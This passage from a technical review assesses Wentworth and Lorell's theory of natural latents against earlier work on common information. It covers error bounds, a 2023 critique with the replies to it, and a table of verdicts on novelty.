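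The guarantee applies only if Bob divides the world into the same X₁ and X₂ and explains nearly all of the dependence between them, and if the agents make the same predictions. Wentworth had reported in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that mixing in a tiny amount of another distribution can undo such results. The guarantee is also only that a translation exists, and the agents still have to find it.

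### How small the errors can be

Approximate versions of common information also predate the 2025 paper. As Karakasis and Saad describe, Salamatian and colleagues relaxed Gács and Körner's requirement by letting someone who knows X₂ remain slightly uncertain about f(X₁). They limited H(f(X₁)|X₂), the same quantity Wentworth and Lorell use to measure redundancy error.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result that is even closer. It defines redundancy error as how much one part still reveals about the latent once the other part is known. C − I is then the smallest possible sum of the two redundancy errors for a variable that mediates exactly. For bits that differ 10% of the time, this sum is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342, or 0.171 for each bit if the errors are equal.

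*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes a three-dimensional region that covers the remaining cases. Two of the dimensions correspond to the redundancy errors and the third to the mediation error. A reviewer should therefore compare approximate natural latents with this region as well as with the two original measures.

The region can be hard to calculate. The post *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* finds the exact trade-off for two measurements that follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. If a correlation of r remains between them once the latent is known, the smallest possible redundancy error for each measurement is

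½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

For ρ = 0.8, the measurements share 0.74 bits. A latent that explains all of this has a redundancy error of at least 0.42 bits for each measurement. If it leaves 0.05 bits unexplained, the minimum falls to 0.26 bits. As ρ approaches 1, the minimum error for a full explanation rises toward half a bit, although it is zero if the measurements are identical. The post relies on Sula and Gastpar's solution to a relaxed version of Wyner's problem, so the trade-off between unexplained information and redundancy error is a minor extension at most.

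This half bit affects one of Wentworth and Lorell's own examples. They expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the second 500. The bias mediates exactly between the two sets. But after someone has seen the first 500 rolls, the second 500 halve the variance of their estimate of the bias, which adds about half a bit of information however many rolls each set contains. By the measure in the 2025 paper, the error is infinite unless someone rounds the bias, because no finite number of rolls reveals it exactly.

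Half a bit may still be a small fraction of the total information. For example, if a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, 1,000 flips give about 4.4 bits of information on it, and a million flips give about 9.4.

Rounding reduces one error but increases the other. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips such a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. But the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority carries at most 1 bit, so at least 2.9 bits remain unexplained. The majority is therefore nearly redundant, but it is a poor mediator and so not a natural latent.

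### The 2023 critique and the replies

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Jenner, Lang and Chan reviewed Wentworth's research before he and Lorell published the mathematics of natural latents. They separated the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information describes those abstractions. They also wrote formal proofs of results that Wentworth had only sketched, including his generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result about which probability distributions have sufficient statistics that stay the same size as the data grow. An appendix to the review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, lists his posts on the subject.

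One of their objections was that the theorems described infinite limits, while people form abstractions from finite data. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The error bounds for natural latents partly address this objection. He also agreed that the theory did not explain how a mind represents its abstractions, and that he had assumed too quickly that abstractions would be low-dimensional.

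The choice of variables caused more disagreement. Suppose a system has four bits, two of which are copies of the same coin toss and two of which are separate tosses, and we divide it into two parts. If each part contains one of the copies, the copied toss is an exact natural latent. If one part contains both copies and the other contains the separate tosses, the parts are independent and the only natural latent is a constant. The theory of natural latents does not specify which division to use.

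Wentworth replied that physics supplies one, because things interact locally and it makes little sense to combine five distant patches of space into one variable. One of the critics doubted that this was enough, since a physicist might reasonably describe many particles by their center of mass and their distances from it, which mixes information from all of them.

Other readers pointed to literature that the theory had not used. One thought that a claim about what all minds learn should draw on learning theory, which studies how much data and computation learning requires. A physicist mentioned quantum Darwinism, a research program in which Wojciech Zurek and others look for facts recorded redundantly in many separate systems. Two years later, the 2025 paper had five references, none of them about common information. As with causal scrubbing, the missing references do not settle whether the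 content is new, but readers had to discover for themselves that Wyner's paper covers the exact case.

### Evidence that minds converge

Another complaint in the critique was that the project had produced no major experiments almost two years after it was announced. Wentworth answered that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right theory. He had used small networks that classify handwritten digits to test an earlier version of the theory, which concerned what information remains relevant at a distance.

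Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find features in neural networks that people can interpret, and Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks develop similar representations. The evidence supports the broad hypothesis, but similar training data could also produce similar concepts, and none of it measures mediation or redundancy errors. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objected that the world may contain so many natural latents that the theory does not single out the few that matter to people.

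A more direct test would estimate the errors for concepts in two separately trained networks, then check whether the concepts with the smallest errors translate best. Some of the tools for this exist. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, presented a method for estimating a relaxed form of K from samples. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* also suggests the testable prediction that, as two observers' views overlap less, their best shared concept loses whole features one at a time instead of gradually blurring.

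### Verdicts on natural latents

| Claim | Closest earlier theory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| When an exact natural latent exists | The equality of K, I and C, 1975 | Relabeling |
| Only natural latents guarantee translation between agents | Common information, as of 2025 | Minor extension |
| The error bound for approximate latents | Approximate common information, as of 2025 | Minor extension |
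| The trade-off for normal distributions | The relaxed version of Wyner's problem | Minor extension |
| Many kinds of minds converge on natural latents | Research on similar representations in neural networks | Undecided |

The first verdict does not apply to the concept of a natural latent as a whole. Combining Wyner's requirement with Gács and Körner's in one definition is at least a reformulation, because it led Wentworth and Lorell to ask which concepts one agent can be sure of finding in another's model. Wang and colleagues used the same exact conditions in 2014, but to find out which random outputs two people could generate without revealing too much to each other.
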